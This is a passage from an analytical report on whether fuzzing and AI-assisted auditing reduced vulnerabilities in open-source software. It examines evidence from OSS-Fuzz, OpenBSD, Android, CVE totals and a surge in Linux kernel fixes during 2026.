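FuzzingBrain then generated 472 harnesses for 58 libraries that Google's Chromium browser uses. In two weeks these led to 30 vulnerability reports, 16 of which maintainers had confirmed by the time of the announcement. About half of the team's 41 newest findings were high severity. They affected heavily tested software such as SQLite, the database engine, and HarfBuzz, which arranges text on screen.

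In the Chromium work, generated harnesses also produced many crashes that were false alarms or not worth reporting. The team's checks rejected 52 crashes, almost two thirds of the total, and it reported the other 30. Kilian and Ingram's near-zero false-positive rate for fuzzing assumes a correct harness, because a harness that misuses a library can make sound code crash. FuzzingBrain gives a false-positive rate of under 5% after these checks, although maintainers had not yet ruled on 33 of the 103 reports.

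Harnesses are now cheap to generate. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026), which describes the team's method, compares generated and human-written OSS-Fuzz harnesses on 100 functions. Their coverage was statistically the same after ten runs of ten minutes each. The generated harnesses cost $1.65 each, so the 472 for Chromium would have cost under $800 at that price. Google's earlier framework produced a working harness for only 64 of the 100 functions. The test is limited because the researchers gave the model functions that people had already chosen to fuzz, and a ten-minute run measures only the start of the coverage curve.

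### How auditors choose their targets

These audits don't show how many vulnerabilities remain in a typical OSS-Fuzz project. Morales picked GStreamer because a flaw in it would open many ways to attack a desktop, and he examined only the plugins that Ubuntu installs by default. GitHub chose its three examples from more than 1,300 projects because bugs had survived in them. FuzzingBrain looked for projects without good coverage when it turned to writing new harnesses. Auditors who find nothing in a well-fuzzed library usually have little reason to publish.

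Google's experiment, the closest to a broad sweep, found 26 vulnerabilities while raising coverage in 272 projects, or fewer than one for every ten projects. Morales found 29 in GStreamer alone, though some of the difference reflects the time Morales spent studying that one target and building inputs for it. A fair estimate of what fuzzing missed would require auditors to pick long-fuzzed projects at random, spend the same effort on each, and publish the results even when they found nothing.

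Weak coverage is common. Görz and colleagues found that only around a third of the projects they studied exceeded 50%, although Google pays rewards for reaching that level. GStreamer's 19% is low, but many projects are closer to it than to bzip2's 93%.

### A failure of deployment or of fuzzing

Most of these cases are arguably weak evidence against fuzzing itself, because nobody had aimed a fuzzer at 81% of GStreamer, at DjVuLibre or at much of Exiv2's writing code, and curl's fuzzing had partly broken. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026), a study of how to catch malicious changes to software, supports this view. It examined 337 code changes in 12 open-source projects. The harnesses that existed at the time covered about 32% of the affected code on average, while modern harnesses typically covered nearly all of it.

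This is a good reason to expect that more fuzzing, done properly, would still find many bugs. It doesn't help users much in the meantime, because the modern harnesses came after the changes and only the older ones protected the code when it was new. Continuous fuzzing has to be judged partly by how people actually run it, and some of them are volunteers who write one harness and move on. Morales also doubted that expert attention could keep up with the growth of OSS-Fuzz, and he hoped that AI agents would fill the gap. In September 2026 he published an AI workflow for fuzzing, described in *AI-powered fuzzing with the GitHub Security Lab Taskflow Agent* (Morales, 2026).

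Adding harnesses will not remove every gap. The cJSON bug was in a function that already had one, and the bugs that need a rare value, a huge input or several seconds of running time remain hard to reach. The maintainer of radare2, a program for analysing compiled code, had used fuzzing and static analysis for years before Anthropic's AI scanner sent him 372 reports in the fall of 2026. He writes in *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) that he found no false positives among them. The reports came with sanitizer crash logs, so a fuzzer would have recognised these errors if it had triggered them. He doesn't say how much of radare2 his fuzzing reached, so this may be another case of missing coverage.

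The best evidence comes from V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, because Google tests it regularly with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built specifically for JavaScript engines. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared six months of Fuzzilli's results with those of BigSleep, Google's LLM-based bug finder. BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37, and 25% of the bugs overlapped. The tools can probably find more of the same bugs than that figure suggests, since developers may fix a bug that one tool reports before the other finds it. In experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was closer to 60%. Even then, each tool missed bugs that the other could find, and Groß recommends that software vendors use both.

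## Vulnerabilities that reach released software

Most people run released versions of software, so the best test of hardening is whether those versions contain fewer serious vulnerabilities than before. Researchers try to measure this from public vulnerability reports. They work out when each flaw entered the code, then check whether, over time, reports become rarer or the reported flaws are newer. The longest record of this kind starts well before continuous fuzzing began.

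### OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. If its vulnerabilities showed no sign of running out, those in less careful projects probably wouldn't either. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied 15 OpenBSD releases from May 1998 to November 2005. They searched old versions of the source code by hand to find when each reported vulnerability first appeared. Of 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already in the first release they studied. At least 61% of the lines of code in the last release had also not changed since the first.

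Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a drop too large to put down to chance. Still, half of the vulnerabilities took at least 2.6 years to find, counting from the first release in the study. The true median is longer because some had not yet been found.

Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models of the discovery rate, and only a logarithmic one fitted. In that model the rate falls roughly as 1/t, the pattern that Böhme and Falk later used for fuzzing. People reported an original vulnerability about every 20 days at the start of the period and about every 42 days at the end. The model implied that people had found 67.6% of the original vulnerabilities, which would leave about 40. That estimate is less reliable, because bugs that are very hard to find barely affect the reports used to fit the model.

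New code showed no clear improvement. The number of vulnerabilities per million new lines ranged from 0 to 33 between releases, with no trend.

The decline is good evidence that old code can become safer, and it happened without continuous fuzzing. It is weaker evidence that the supply of vulnerabilities was being depleted, because the researchers, like Rescorla, had no measure of search effort. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) concluded from a decade of data that factors outside the software affect the discovery rate much more than the software's quality does. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that in Mozilla's software and the Apache Tomcat web server, the number of people committing security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. A year with few discoveries may therefore mean only that fewer people were working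 on security.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020. They collected 263 vulnerabilities. The 114 from after the original study average about 8 a year, down from about 20 a year before. They also collected 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. In both projects, vulnerabilities per line of code fell from release to release, but newly written code did not become reliably safer.

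Part of that fall is not real, because the researchers could count only vulnerabilities found by 2020. By then, a release from 2012 had been open to scrutiny for eight years and one from 2019 for about a year. Half of the Firefox vulnerabilities lasted more than 308 days and a quarter lasted more than two years, so the newest releases look cleaner than they are, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. Their study also can't separate the effect of fuzzing from that of Mozilla's other security work, such as paying outsiders for bug reports.

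### Vulnerabilities are not getting younger

If continuous fuzzing catches mistakes soon after developers make them, vulnerabilities should be younger when developers fix them. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) measured the age of vulnerabilities at the time of the fix in 11 large C and C++ projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Chromium and OpenSSL. They linked 5,914 CVEs to the changes that fixed them. Like Keller and colleagues, they used the version history to estimate when each flaw was introduced, but they averaged the dates of the last edits to the repaired lines and nearby lines, giving more weight to dates that came up more often.

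The estimate for a single vulnerability can be wrong by years, but the errors largely cancel out in averages. On 1,171 vulnerabilities with known origins, the method overstated the average lifespan by 117 days. Li and Paxson's method, which produced the 438-day median, understated it by 347 days on the same test. The difference in lifespan between their vulnerabilities and the OSS-Fuzz bugs is therefore hard to judge.

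The average vulnerability lasted 1,501 days, or about four years. Chromium had the shortest average, at 758 days, and the network tool tcpdump the longest, at 3,169. Heavy fuzzing should produce a short average like Chromium's, but the researchers point out that security procedures and the pace of code changes could also explain differences between projects.

Across all the projects, the average age of a vulnerability at its fix rose by about 43 days a year. The rise was clear in Chromium, Linux and the Apache web server, while in Firefox the age was stable or fell slightly. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it more likely that developers are adding vulnerabilities about as fast as they fix them, in code that is itself getting older, than that they are adding few new ones and clearing out the old. In the second case young vulnerabilities should become scarce, but the distribution of ages kept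 the same shape and stretched. However, in some projects, especially Chromium, the age of vulnerabilities rose more slowly than the age of the code, which suggests that the oldest parts are maturing.

They also tested the effect of fuzzing directly, using the Linux kernel from 2011 to 2020. Modern fuzzers reached the kernel around 2016 and mainly find memory errors. The researchers expected the average age of memory-related vulnerabilities to jump as fuzzers found old ones, then fall well below that of other vulnerabilities. Instead, the two groups followed much the same trend throughout. One reason may be that fuzzers never finished finding the old vulnerabilities. Two of the five longest-lived vulnerabilities with known origins were in USB drivers, and Syzkaller found them after about 13 years, once people had extended it to test that part of the kernel.

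But the test could easily miss a real benefit because it includes only vulnerabilities with CVEs. Suppose people find 50 one-year-old and 50 seven-year-old vulnerabilities each year, for an average age of 4 years. If fuzzing now catches 30 of the younger ones before release, they never receive CVEs. The average age rises to 5.3 years, even though users face 30 fewer vulnerabilities. Alexopoulos and colleagues note that developers had fixed more than 3,000 bugs found by syzkaller, most of them without CVEs, and that some were not memory errors. The comparison group therefore benefited from fuzzing too. They call the effect of fuzzing on security an open problem.

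### Android's falling count

The most encouraging figures for a widely used product come from Android. Google publishes a regular bulletin of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities in Android. Google (2022) reported that the number of memory errors in the bulletin fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Google (2024) projected 36 for all of 2024, based on 27 by September. Google also gave the share of all vulnerabilities that were memory errors, so the number of other vulnerabilities can be calculated.

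| Year | Memory errors | Share of all vulnerabilities | Other vulnerabilities (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | about 150 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected) | 24% | about 115 |

In 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time, according to Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*.

The total roughly halved, even though other kinds of vulnerability became more common. Memory errors, the kind that declined, were also the most dangerous. In 2022 they were only 36% of the total but 86% of the critical vulnerabilities and 89% of those that attackers could exploit remotely. They also made up 78% of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have used against Android devices over the previous few years, but because that figure pools several years, it doesn't show whether attacks became rarer.

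Google credits a change of programming language. Around 2019 the Android team began to write more of its new code in memory-safe languages, mainly Java, Kotlin and Rust, which prevent most memory errors automatically. Developers left most of the old C and C++ code in place and changed it only to fix bugs. By Android 13, in 2022, most new code was in a memory-safe language.

The argument for leaving the old code alone is that the number of vulnerabilities in it falls over time. If the average vulnerability lasts 2.5 years, as Google observed in Android and Chromium, 1/e² of the original number remain after five years, so code of that age has 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. With the four-year lifespan that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, it has 3.4 times fewer. Google simulated a codebase that doubles every six years during a ten-year move to safe languages. Memory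 errors dropped sharply by the end, even though the codebase contained more unsafe code than at the start.

In the stock equation, the new languages reduce the inflow of bugs, b, but don't change the removal rate, r. Android's old memory errors decline only because people and tools, including fuzzers, keep finding them. Google's explanation therefore offers an alternative to fuzzing as the reason for the fall, but it still depends on something like fuzzing to clear the old code.

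### Languages or fuzzing

The evidence that Rust prevents memory errors is very strong. Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code, about five million lines, has had one potential memory vulnerability, a buffer overflow in an image decoder that the team fixed before any public release. That is 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million historically for Android's C and C++.

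The comparison is slightly biased toward Rust because people have had less time to search the newer code, and because some of the C and C++ components in the historical record, such as media and Bluetooth, were unusually vulnerable. But even if Android's C and C++ had only 50 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, that rate would still be 250 times Rust's.

It is much less certain that the change of language caused the whole fall in Android's numbers. In the same years, Google increased fuzzing of its existing code, put memory-error detectors on phones in use, and introduced Scudo, a memory allocator that makes some overflows impossible to exploit. In 2022 it acknowledged other possible explanations, but argued that these tools could not account for the shift because other projects had adopted them without a similar change. This is the best argument against giving fuzzing most of the credit,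 but it would be stronger if Google had named the projects and shown that they fuzzed as thoroughly as it did.

A rough calculation suggests that the language change can't explain the whole drop either. With an average lifespan of 2.5 years and constant search effort, the number of vulnerabilities found each year can fall by at most about a third a year, even if developers add no new ones. Starting from 223 in 2019, that would leave about 30 in 2024, close to the projected 36. But developers were still adding unsafe code. In Android 13, C and C++ made up 79% of new native code, the low-level code that Rust is meant to take over. If the inflow of memory errors had fallen steadily to half its 2019 level by 2024, the same calculation would give about 160 that year.

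The calculation assumes that 2019 was a typical year, and Google describes the number of reports in 2023 as unusually high. Even so, the gap between 160 and 36 is hard to attribute to chance. Developers may have written safer C++, testing may have caught more bugs before release, or fewer outsiders may have been searching for memory errors. Google also noticed that the actual decline was larger than its simulation predicted and suggested that its work on unsafe code might explain the difference.

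We can't tell from the bulletin how much of that work was fuzzing. A C++ bug that a fuzzer catches before release never appears in the bulletin, just as if the developer had written the code in Rust. If the fuzzer finds an old bug, the count goes up by one and later counts may be lower. To separate the two explanations, Google could publish each year's memory errors in C and C++ by the age of the code and whether a harness reached it. If old, fuzzed code improved faster than unfuzzed code of the same age, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of what fuzzing added.

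Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 defenses against AI-driven vulnerability research, and rated only memory-safe languages "strong". They based the rating on security improvements measured over several years in real use, but did not test whether other changes helped, and the Android data come from Google. Chrome's record may soon be equally hard to interpret, since Google has replaced Chromium's parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions.

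### Why CVE totals mislead

The total number of CVEs rose, in contrast to the trend in Android's bulletin. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new records from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. By mid-November the year's total had passed 100,000, according to the news site Clubic. The increase does not mean that software became twice as dangerous in a year.

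One reason for the increase is that more people were searching. Among the records that credit a finder, the number of different finders rose from 3,987 to 10,326, and 70% of the credits went to people or organizations that had never received one before. AI tools probably explain much of this, although few records name a tool. Filing practices also affect the count. Six organizations that issue CVEs, including GitHub, Oracle and Microsoft, accounted for two thirds of the increase. In the data collected by Shi and colleagues, 136 of the 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities had no CVE, and 175 of the Firefox CVEs each covered more than one vulnerability.

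The catalogue also dates a vulnerability by its publication, which may be long after a developer introduced it. Among bugs that Lbath and colleagues could date, monthly reports of severe ones at least ten years old ran at between six and eleven times their 2025 level in the four months to October 2026. Users were already exposed to those bugs and will be safer once they receive the fixes. The share of records rated high or critical also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56%, so the increase was not only in trivial reports.

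Few vulnerabilities lead to attacks. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos give an upper estimate of about 6% and cite another estimate of 2.6% for 2019. They attribute the difference mainly to timing. The number of CVEs grows quickly while the number that attackers exploit stays fairly constant, so they expect the share to keep falling.

Clubic reported that the security firm VulnCheck found the share of vulnerabilities that are exploited holding at around 1.4% in 2026. If so, the more than doubled total of vulnerabilities implies about 1,400 exploited ones, up from fewer than 700 in 2025. Some of the increase could come from better detection of attacks. Attacks have not obviously become faster. The median time from a CVE's publication to its listing in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities has stayed between 2 and 5 days since 2022.

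The useful measure for judging fuzzing is the number of exploitable vulnerabilities per year in released versions of the fuzzed code, compared with the number in similar code that nobody fuzzed. It is much narrower than any of these totals.

### A study that could measure the effect

OSS-Fuzz offers a natural way to make that comparison, because projects joined at different times. Researchers could compare each project before and after it joined with similar projects that had not yet joined. Suppose that severe vulnerabilities in released versions fall from 10 to 6 a year in projects that join, and from 10 to 8 in the others over the same period. The estimated effect of joining is a reduction of 2, because the other 2 would probably have disappeared anyway. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design:

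effect = (after − before) for projects that joined − (after − before) for projects that had not

The researchers would have to exclude vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz found, since their number jumps as soon as a project joins and would make fuzzing look harmful. They could count vulnerabilities that outside researchers, AI auditors or attackers found in released versions. Google concentrates on widely used projects, so projects that join later make a better comparison group than projects that never join. Some may already run fuzzers privately, which would make the estimated effect too small. The researchers would also have to check that the two groups followed similar trends beforehand, because a project might join just after an embarrassing vulnerability, when its next year would probably have been quieter anyway.

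The study would need many projects. Suppose a typical project has two severe vulnerabilities a year that people find by means other than fuzzing, and fuzzing prevents a quarter of them. With 200 projects in each group, the fuzzed group would have 100 fewer vulnerabilities a year, about two and a half times the variation expected from chance. With 20 projects in each group, it would have 10 fewer, which is less than the chance variation. In practice vulnerabilities cluster, so the researchers would need more projects or more years of data.

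Joining OSS-Fuzz is also a poor measure of how much fuzzing a project gets, as GStreamer's low coverage shows. A finer version of the study would compare functions that harnesses reached early with similar functions in the same project that they reached late or never. This would control for differences between maintainers, but the comparison could still be biased because developers may write harnesses first for the code they consider most dangerous.

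Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind. The kernel comparison by Alexopoulos and colleagues comes closest, but it covers one project and compares types of vulnerability instead of fuzzed and unfuzzed code.

AI auditors could supply the independent search that such a study needs. Researchers could run the same model with the same budget on every project in both groups, date each bug it found and compare the bugs introduced before and after the project joined. They would have to run it on current versions, because a model searching an old release might recognise vulnerabilities from fixes and reports in its training data, and so find the bugs people had already found.

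## The Linux kernel before and after AI auditing

The Linux kernel has the longest public record that covers both fuzzing and AI auditing. Its developers keep a history of every change, syzbot has sent them fuzzing reports since 2017, and people have used AI tools to search it for bugs on a large scale since the start of 2026. Researchers can therefore measure the same code in the same way before and after AI auditing.

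### Nine years of syzbot reports

Syzbot's team gives totals in conference talks, and other people have counted the entries on its public dashboard. The table below combines Vyukov's 2019 figures, Biggers's 2022 count of open reports in *Auto-invalidating old syzbot reports?*, figures from two talks by syzbot developer Aleksandr Nogikh (*7 years of continuous kernel fuzzing*, 2023, and *syzbot ci*, 2025), and counts from two papers on automated repair, *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) and *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (2026).

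| Date | Reported | Fixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,281 | 1,523 | 758 |
| June 2022 | – | – | 888 |
| November 2023 | about 6,000 | over 4,800 | – |
| November 2025 | – | over 6,500 | over 1,500 |
| December 2025 | over 13,500 | – | – |
| April 2026 | – | over 7,000 | – |

The figures in the "reported" column can't all be compared with one another. *Automating Kernel Bug Fixes* (Nogikh, 2026) gives syzbot's current rate as about 1,500 bugs a year, so a total of 6,000 in late 2023 should have reached only about 9,000 two years later. The team probably changed what it counts. The fixed and open columns are more useful. From 2019 to 2025 the number of fixed bugs more than quadrupled while the number of open ones doubled, so fixed bugs rose from 67% to about 81% of the two combined.

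That share makes the record look better than it is, because a report can leave the open list without a fix. Syzbot closes some old reports automatically. Of the 888 open reports that Biggers counted, 577 were more than a year old, and he noted that old reports often describe bugs that developers have already fixed. Bai and colleagues found only 364 open reports in the data they published in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the more than 1,500 open reports the year before.

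In 2019 syzbot was finding about three bugs a day, or 1,100 a year, so the rate has not fallen since. Some of the bugs come from new targets. *Syzbot BoF (2025)*, by Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, describes an overhaul of the fuzzing of KVM, the kernel's system for running virtual machines, and the first fuzzing of kernel code written in Rust, which produced eight findings. New bugs have become rare in some older targets. Developers have fixed 324 syzbot bugs in bpf, which runs small user-supplied programs inside the kernel, and the April 2026 syzbot report on bpf lists one new bug for the month, though one month is too short to show that the bugs are running out.

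Syzbot finds the median bug 51 days after it enters the kernel, but a quarter take more than 291 days. According to Nogikh, developers fix 52% of the bugs that syzbot finds within a week and 24% of those it finds after more than a year, so counts of fixed bugs include too few long-lived ones. Knowing which change caused a crash helps, as it did at Google. Developers dealt with 42% of reports within 50 days when syzbot identified the change, and 24% when it didn't.

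A fix in the current kernel also doesn't always reach the long-term versions that many distributions ship. According to Nogikh's 2023 talk, syzbot listed 421 open bugs in long-term version 5.15 that October. Of these, 96 no longer occurred in the current kernel, probably because developers had fixed them there without copying the fixes back to 5.15.

Developers also disagree about how much these bugs matter. In a July 2026 mailing-list thread, *Policy regarding linux-next only changes*, file-system developer Theodore Tso wrote that the syzbot bugs he sees require administrator rights or a deliberately corrupted disk image. He added that ["not all bugs are worth fixing"](Tso) unless companies pay for the work. Tetsuo Handa replied that a minor bug in one module can stop syzbot from reaching serious bugs elsewhere. Both can be right. If many of the bugs are like those Tso describes, though,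 syzbot's totals are a poor measure of danger.

### Tracing each fix to the code it repairs

Syzbot's totals cover only its own bugs. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) counts every recorded kernel fix, whoever found the bug. Anthropic's Claude models gathered and analysed the data and wrote nearly all of the text under Beale's direction.

The method relies on a kernel convention. A developer who fixes a bug normally adds a line beginning "Fixes:" to the description of the commit (a recorded change to the source code). The line identifies the earlier commit that caused the bug. If that earlier commit was itself a fix, the new one is a follow-up to it. The count misses fixes without this line, so it is a minimum.

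Beale measured three populations of commits:

- **CVE fixes** are 18,726 commits from 2021 to 2026 that repaired a bug with a kernel CVE. The kernel project began assigning its own CVEs in February 2024 and added them to earlier fixes afterwards.
- **Tagged fixes** are the 141,406 measurable commits from 2014 to 2026 with a "Fixes:" tag. They include the CVE fixes.
- **Ordinary commits** are the changes without a tag, about 733,000 since October 2015.

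Ordinary commits provide a comparison. An increase in follow-ups to fixes would suggest that the repairs had got worse, unless follow-ups to ordinary commits increased too, in which case people may simply have been finding more bugs everywhere.

### Steady rates from 2018 to 2025

The median CVE fix changed 7 lines, both for bugs less than a year old and for bugs more than four years old. The commits that introduced the bugs had a median of 156 lines. Kernel developers often split one repair into several commits, and when Beale grouped commits that seemed to belong together, the median fix rose to 12 lines.

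Every 100 tagged fixes from 2018 to 2023 led to about five follow-up fixes within 180 days and seven or eight within two years. These rates did not improve over the six years.

Larger fixes needed more follow-ups, but the number grew more slowly than the size. For a fix of s lines, the expected number within two years was roughly

N = 0.004 + 0.013 × s^0.7

This gives 0.07 follow-ups for a 10-line fix and about five times as many, 0.33, for a 100-line fix. Fixes needed about 14% more repairs than ordinary code of the same size and age.

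The number of follow-ups per fix also grew with the logarithm of time, as in the 1/t model of fuzzing. It was 0.052 after 180 days, 0.064 after a year and 0.076 after two years, so each doubling of the time added about 0.012.

### What the steady rates show about fuzzing

Kernel fixes that were three to five years old needed 3.9 follow-up fixes per 1,000 fix-years in 2019 and 4.8 in 2025 (a fix-year is one fix remaining in the kernel for one year). The fixes measured in 2019 were written between 2014 and 2016, before syzbot or in its first weeks, while those measured in 2025 had been under continuous fuzzing since they were written. If fuzzing had been clearing bugs out of new code early, the rate should have fallen.

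A decade of fuzzing therefore probably did not greatly reduce the rate at which people found bugs in kernel code of a given age. But several things could hide a smaller benefit.

Most importantly, syzbot's bugs are a small part of the total. Developers fixed about 1,700 of them between November 2023 and November 2025, or 850 a year, which is around 6% of the roughly 14,000 tagged fixes the kernel received each year. Even if syzbot had eliminated every bug it could find, the overall rate of fixes might have barely changed.

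Developers also used the "Fixes:" tag more often over time. Among fixes they marked for older stable kernels, which can be identified without the tag, 64% had it in 2018–2021 and 81% in 2024–25. If the recorded number of follow-ups stayed flat, the true number could therefore have fallen by about a fifth. For ordinary code, however, the recorded rate rose by 37% between 2018–19 and 2024–25, slightly more than better tagging would explain, so there is no sign of a fall there.

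As the stock equation implies, steady rates also don't show how many bugs remained. They don't show what would have happened without syzbot or, because Beale counts all fixes equally, how many of the bugs were exploitable.

### The break in 2026

Follow-up rates for old code began to climb at the start of 2026. The table shows follow-ups per 1,000 fix-years, grouped by the age of the fix that needed repair.

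| Age of the fix | 2019 | 2025 | Jan–Apr 2026 | May–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 days | 314 | 275 | 247 | 133 |
| 30–180 days | 69 | 69 | 82 | 72 |
| 180 days–1 year | 26 | 23 | 33 | 52 |
| 1–3 years | 9.5 | 9.7 | 17 | 31 |
| 3–5 years | 3.9 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 11 |
| 5–11 years | – | 2.0 | 4.1 | 6.9 |

Fixes to ordinary code also rose. Beale divided the number of fixes to code more than 180 days old by the number expected for code of that age at the 2018–2025 rates. This multiplier was 1.2 in the last quarter of 2025, then 1.5, 2.5 and 3.9 in the first three quarters of 2026.

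The 3.9 multiplier is too high because developers were also recording fixes more completely. The multiplier is 3.4 when measured against the most recent year alone. Dividing that by a further 1.12 to 1.15 to account for better tagging brings it to about 3.0, with a range of 2.5 to 3.4.

Fixes rose most in older code. From April to September 2026, ordinary code from 2024–25 received 2.5 times its normal number of fixes, and code from 2015–16 received 6.1 times its normal number. The median age of a bug at its CVE fix rose from a little over three years to 4.9 years. *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* (Whittaker, 2026) describes an example of an old bug, GhostLock. An AI platform called VEGA found it in the futex code, which programs use to coordinate access to shared memory. The bug lets any local user take full control of the machine in about five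 seconds, with a reported success rate of 97%.

The core of the kernel, which developers fuzz and review most heavily, rose more than the drivers for hardware devices.

| Area | Fixes to old code per quarter, year to Sep 2025 | Jul–Sep 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filesystems | 178 | 901 | 5.1× |
| Core kernel | 79 | 380 | 4.8× |
| Networking core | 187 | 857 | 4.6× |
| Memory management | 58 | 220 | 3.8× |
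| Drivers | 1,211 | 4,116 | 3.4× |
| Architecture-specific code | 268 | 713 | 2.7× |

This is the strongest evidence in the kernel record against the idea that years of fuzzing had removed nearly all the bugs from the code it covers. The evidence is limited because the figures don't adjust for the size or age of each area, and researchers may have preferred to look in the core, where a bug affects more machines. Even so, old code in the best-tested areas contained thousands of bugs that people could find once they had better tools.

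The new fixes don't seem to be trivial. The share with a CVE rose from 22% to 38%, and the number with one rose from about 500 a quarter to 3,100. Fixes that mention a use-after-free, where the kernel keeps using memory it has already released, rose from 78 a quarter to 607. However, kernel developers assign a CVE to any fix with a plausible security consequence, so none of these counts measures how many bugs an attacker could exploit.

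CVE counts per release follow a similar pattern. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernels, counted about 500 per release from version 6.9 to 6.19, according to TechSpot (2026). The count passed 1,000 with version 7.0, reached 1,500 with 7.2, and was close to 2,000 by September 1, according to it-daily's *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026). These counts cover the vulnerabilities fixed in each release, not those introduced in it. When asked online for a graph of vulnerabilities introduced per release, Kroah-Hartman replied that version 5.15, from 2021, had the most.

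### Whether AI caused the break

Code in an old commit doesn't change, so a sudden rise in the bugs people find there must come mainly from more or better searching. The question is whether AI accounts for the change in searching.

The direct evidence comes from a second tag, "Assisted-by:", which the kernel project began asking developers to use in January 2026 to declare AI help. From July to September, 2,457 of the 8,183 fixes to old code (30%) had this tag, compared with six fixes in the last quarter of 2025. Their number equals 42% of the increase. Without them, the multiplier would still be about 2.1 after the same corrections.

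Many of the remaining fixes probably involved AI too. The project dropped the tag in October because maintainers had decided it was unreliable. According to the commit that removed it, actual use of language models was "far more widespread". First-time authors wrote 3,149 fixes to old code in the third quarter, 38% of all such fixes, up from 258 in the last quarter of 2025. Of the 30 people, groups and automated systems that developers credited most often with reporting bugs from April to September, 25 had no credit in the previous year. AI seems the most likely reason that so many newcomers began working on old kernel code within a few months.

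Fuzzing can't explain the rise in fixes to old code. The number of these fixes rose by about 5,800 between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, nearly four times what syzbot finds in a year. A general increase in code changes doesn't explain the rise either. Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, estimated in May that recent releases had only about 20% more commits than usual, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel Bugs*.

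Reports to the kernel's private security list changed at the same time. Willy Tarreau, quoted by Willison (2026), said that the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. This later rose to about ten a week, but he said the additional reports were worthless AI output. From the start of 2026 the list received five to ten a day, and most were correct. Different people also began to report the same bug almost daily, which Tarreau said had never happened before. This would be expected if many of them were using similar models.

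Beale fairly describes the evidence as strong but circumstantial. AI is still very likely the main cause. The data can't show how much of the change came from AI finding bugs that experts would have missed and how much came from AI letting many more people search.

### Review, testing and the quality of new fixes

Fixes to old code tripled between April–September 2025 and the same months of 2026, from 4,498 to 13,562. Recorded review nearly kept pace because there were 50% more reviewers and each reviewed about 70% more fixes. The share of fixes with a reviewer's tag fell only from 54% to 49%, while the share with a tester's tag fell from 12% to 7%. Maintainers sometimes review or test without adding a tag, so the true shares are higher in both years. The median time from writing a fix to its acceptance hardly changed, at about five days.

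Less testing should eventually lead to more faulty repairs, but so far the new fixes have needed fewer follow-ups. Fixes from May to July 2026 drew an average of 0.010 to 0.014 follow-ups each within 30 days, about half the 2025 rate. Beale suggests that the fixes may be better, since AI tools helped to write or check many of them, or easier, since they repair isolated old bugs. Beale also suggests that developers may be too busy with old code to look closely at new fixes. The number of quick follow-ups stayed at about 30 a month while the number of fixes doubled and tripled, which fits the idea that a limited number of people check recent work.

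Follow-ups to the mid-2026 fixes will climb back to the normal level within a year or two if the problem is lack of attention, and will stay low if the fixes are better. The first six-month figures will be complete in late December 2026 and January 2027, and the one-year figures in mid-2027.

### Three readings of the rise

Beale gives three readings of what is happening to the stock of old bugs, and more than one could apply at once. The first is depletion, in which people are working through a finite backlog and the rate of fixing will peak and fall even though the tools remain just as good. Tarreau leaned this way in March, writing that "we could in fact be purging a long backlog" (quoted by rgmoore, 2026, in *Significant raise of reports*). The second is continuing improvement, in which better tools keep finding harder bugs, so the rate keeps rising and can hide any depletion. The third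 is saturated capacity, in which the rate levels off because people can't search or repair any faster, although many bugs remain.

No age group of code had peaked by September. The larger rise in older code could mean that AI is especially good at hard bugs, since the easy ones in old code are mostly gone. That is Beale's suggestion, but a tool that speeds up every search equally would also produce the pattern. In the 1/t model, if a new tool finds every bug k times as fast, then after τ years the multiplier for code that was t years old when the tool arrived is

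k(t + τ) / (t + kτ)

With k = 6 and half a year of use, the calculated multiplier is 4.8 for ten-year-old code and 2.3 for one-year-old code. The observed multipliers were 6.1 and 2.5. The younger code has a lower multiplier because it had more easy bugs left, and the faster search uses them up. If this explanation is right, some depletion has already begun, even though the total is still rising.

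An experiment at Arizona State University is the best evidence for continuing improvement. According to WeLiveSecurity, a blog run by the security company ESET, Yan Shoshitaishvili described it in a keynote at the Black Hat conference in 2026. He and a team of undergraduates had found about 300 kernel vulnerabilities with older GPT models, and had read that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found 479. They attributed the difference to the workflow around the model, meaning the steps that software takes it through. After building similar workflows around three GPT models, they found about 600. They then trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities and found about 1,000, more than they could write up and report.

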